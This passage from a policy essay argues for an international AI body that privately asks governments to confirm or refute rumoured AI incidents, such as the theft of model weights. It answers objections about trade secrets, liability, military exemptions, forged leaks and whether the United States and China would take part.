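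If the memo is a forgery, the company may find no unusual transfer in its logs. Missing logs or a skilled intruder could produce the same result, so the AI body would have to ask what the company had checked. It could then tell other states that X had examined the records and found no theft, which would help the company more than another refusal to comment.

### The case for asking

Asking a state privately is easier than most other ways of checking a rumour, because it doesn't require inspectors, secret intelligence or a finding that anybody has broken a rule. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, up from 233 the year before. If the AI body asked about one in ten, it would send about 36 requests a year, compared with the 255 WHO sent in 2025. Each request about AI would probably take more work than one about an outbreak, but governments that host large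 AI companies could still manage that number.

States would also gain a way to correct false rumours, as China did when it answered WHO's questions about sick children in 2023. A government accused of hiding a stolen model could give its evidence to an organisation that other governments had agreed to use, instead of issuing a denial that nobody could check. The benefit depends on the AI body's reputation, which would take years to build.

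Because the AI body would receive reports from several countries, it might also notice a pattern that no single government could see, such as the same kind of break-in at three developers.

### Four objections and the replies to them

Companies have good reason to fear for their trade secrets, because a full account of a theft could reveal where a developer keeps its weights, how it protects them and which model it values most. Some of the AI body's staff would also come from countries with rival companies. But answering the request about the memo would not require the weights, the training methods or a plan of the security system. The nuclear inspectorate already handles commercial secrets, and Scher and colleagues note that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. The AI body would have to reject Scher and colleagues' rule that the United States and China receive everything.

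Companies might also worry that regulators or victims would use their answers against them. International aviation rules keep safety investigations separate from questions of blame, and India's guidelines include a planned incident database that carries no threat of penalties. The AI body's members could similarly bar regulators from using a company's answer to the body as evidence for a fine, while leaving them free to find their own evidence. This protection should not cover false answers, or companies would have little to lose by denying a theft.

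Military use is harder to deal with. A government may refuse to discuss a model that its army uses, and North Korea's refusal to open two sites it called military shows how quickly such a dispute can grow. But exempting all military systems would encourage governments to call any embarrassing project military. The best compromise may be to let a state withhold details if it confirms that it is doing so and says whether the incident could affect other countries. The AI body could then count how often each state used the exemption. Other states would still have to trust the government's account in some of the most dangerous cases.

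A rival could also plant a forged memo to make a company reveal something. Worse, a government that had stolen the weights could learn from a question whether anybody had noticed. Even after screening removes some forgeries, false leaks may well outnumber true ones. That is a reason to ask privately and not to treat a question as evidence of guilt. Asking privately does not protect X if the thief is a member that receives the AI body's warnings. The AI body could leave out how the company discovered the theft and delay the warning briefly while Y secured the server, but some risk would remain.

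The most serious objection is that the United States and China might refuse to join. Most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries, so the body's powers would be strongest over states with less AI development to ask about. Schwab and colleagues describe a Chatham House argument that private control of data and rivalry between states block meaningful coordination, and that only a cross-border AI crisis would make it feasible. Even then, governments would need existing institutions to build on.

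Each of the two countries has a selfish reason to join, since it would like answers about the other's laboratories. The draft superintelligence treaty relies on this interest. But the interest is a weak basis for cooperation if each government thinks it will learn more from its own spies than from an honest reply, or if it has more to hide than to learn.

Other states could start without the United States and China. Victims' governments and the European AI Office could answer some questions about American or Chinese developers, although the EU would need to agree to share what it learned. A country that hosts a rented server could preserve the server's contents. The AI body could also send questions to countries outside the agreement, which would be free to ignore them. If only an American or Chinese company's logs could confirm a theft, a smaller group of states would probably learn no more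 than the newspaper that published the memo.
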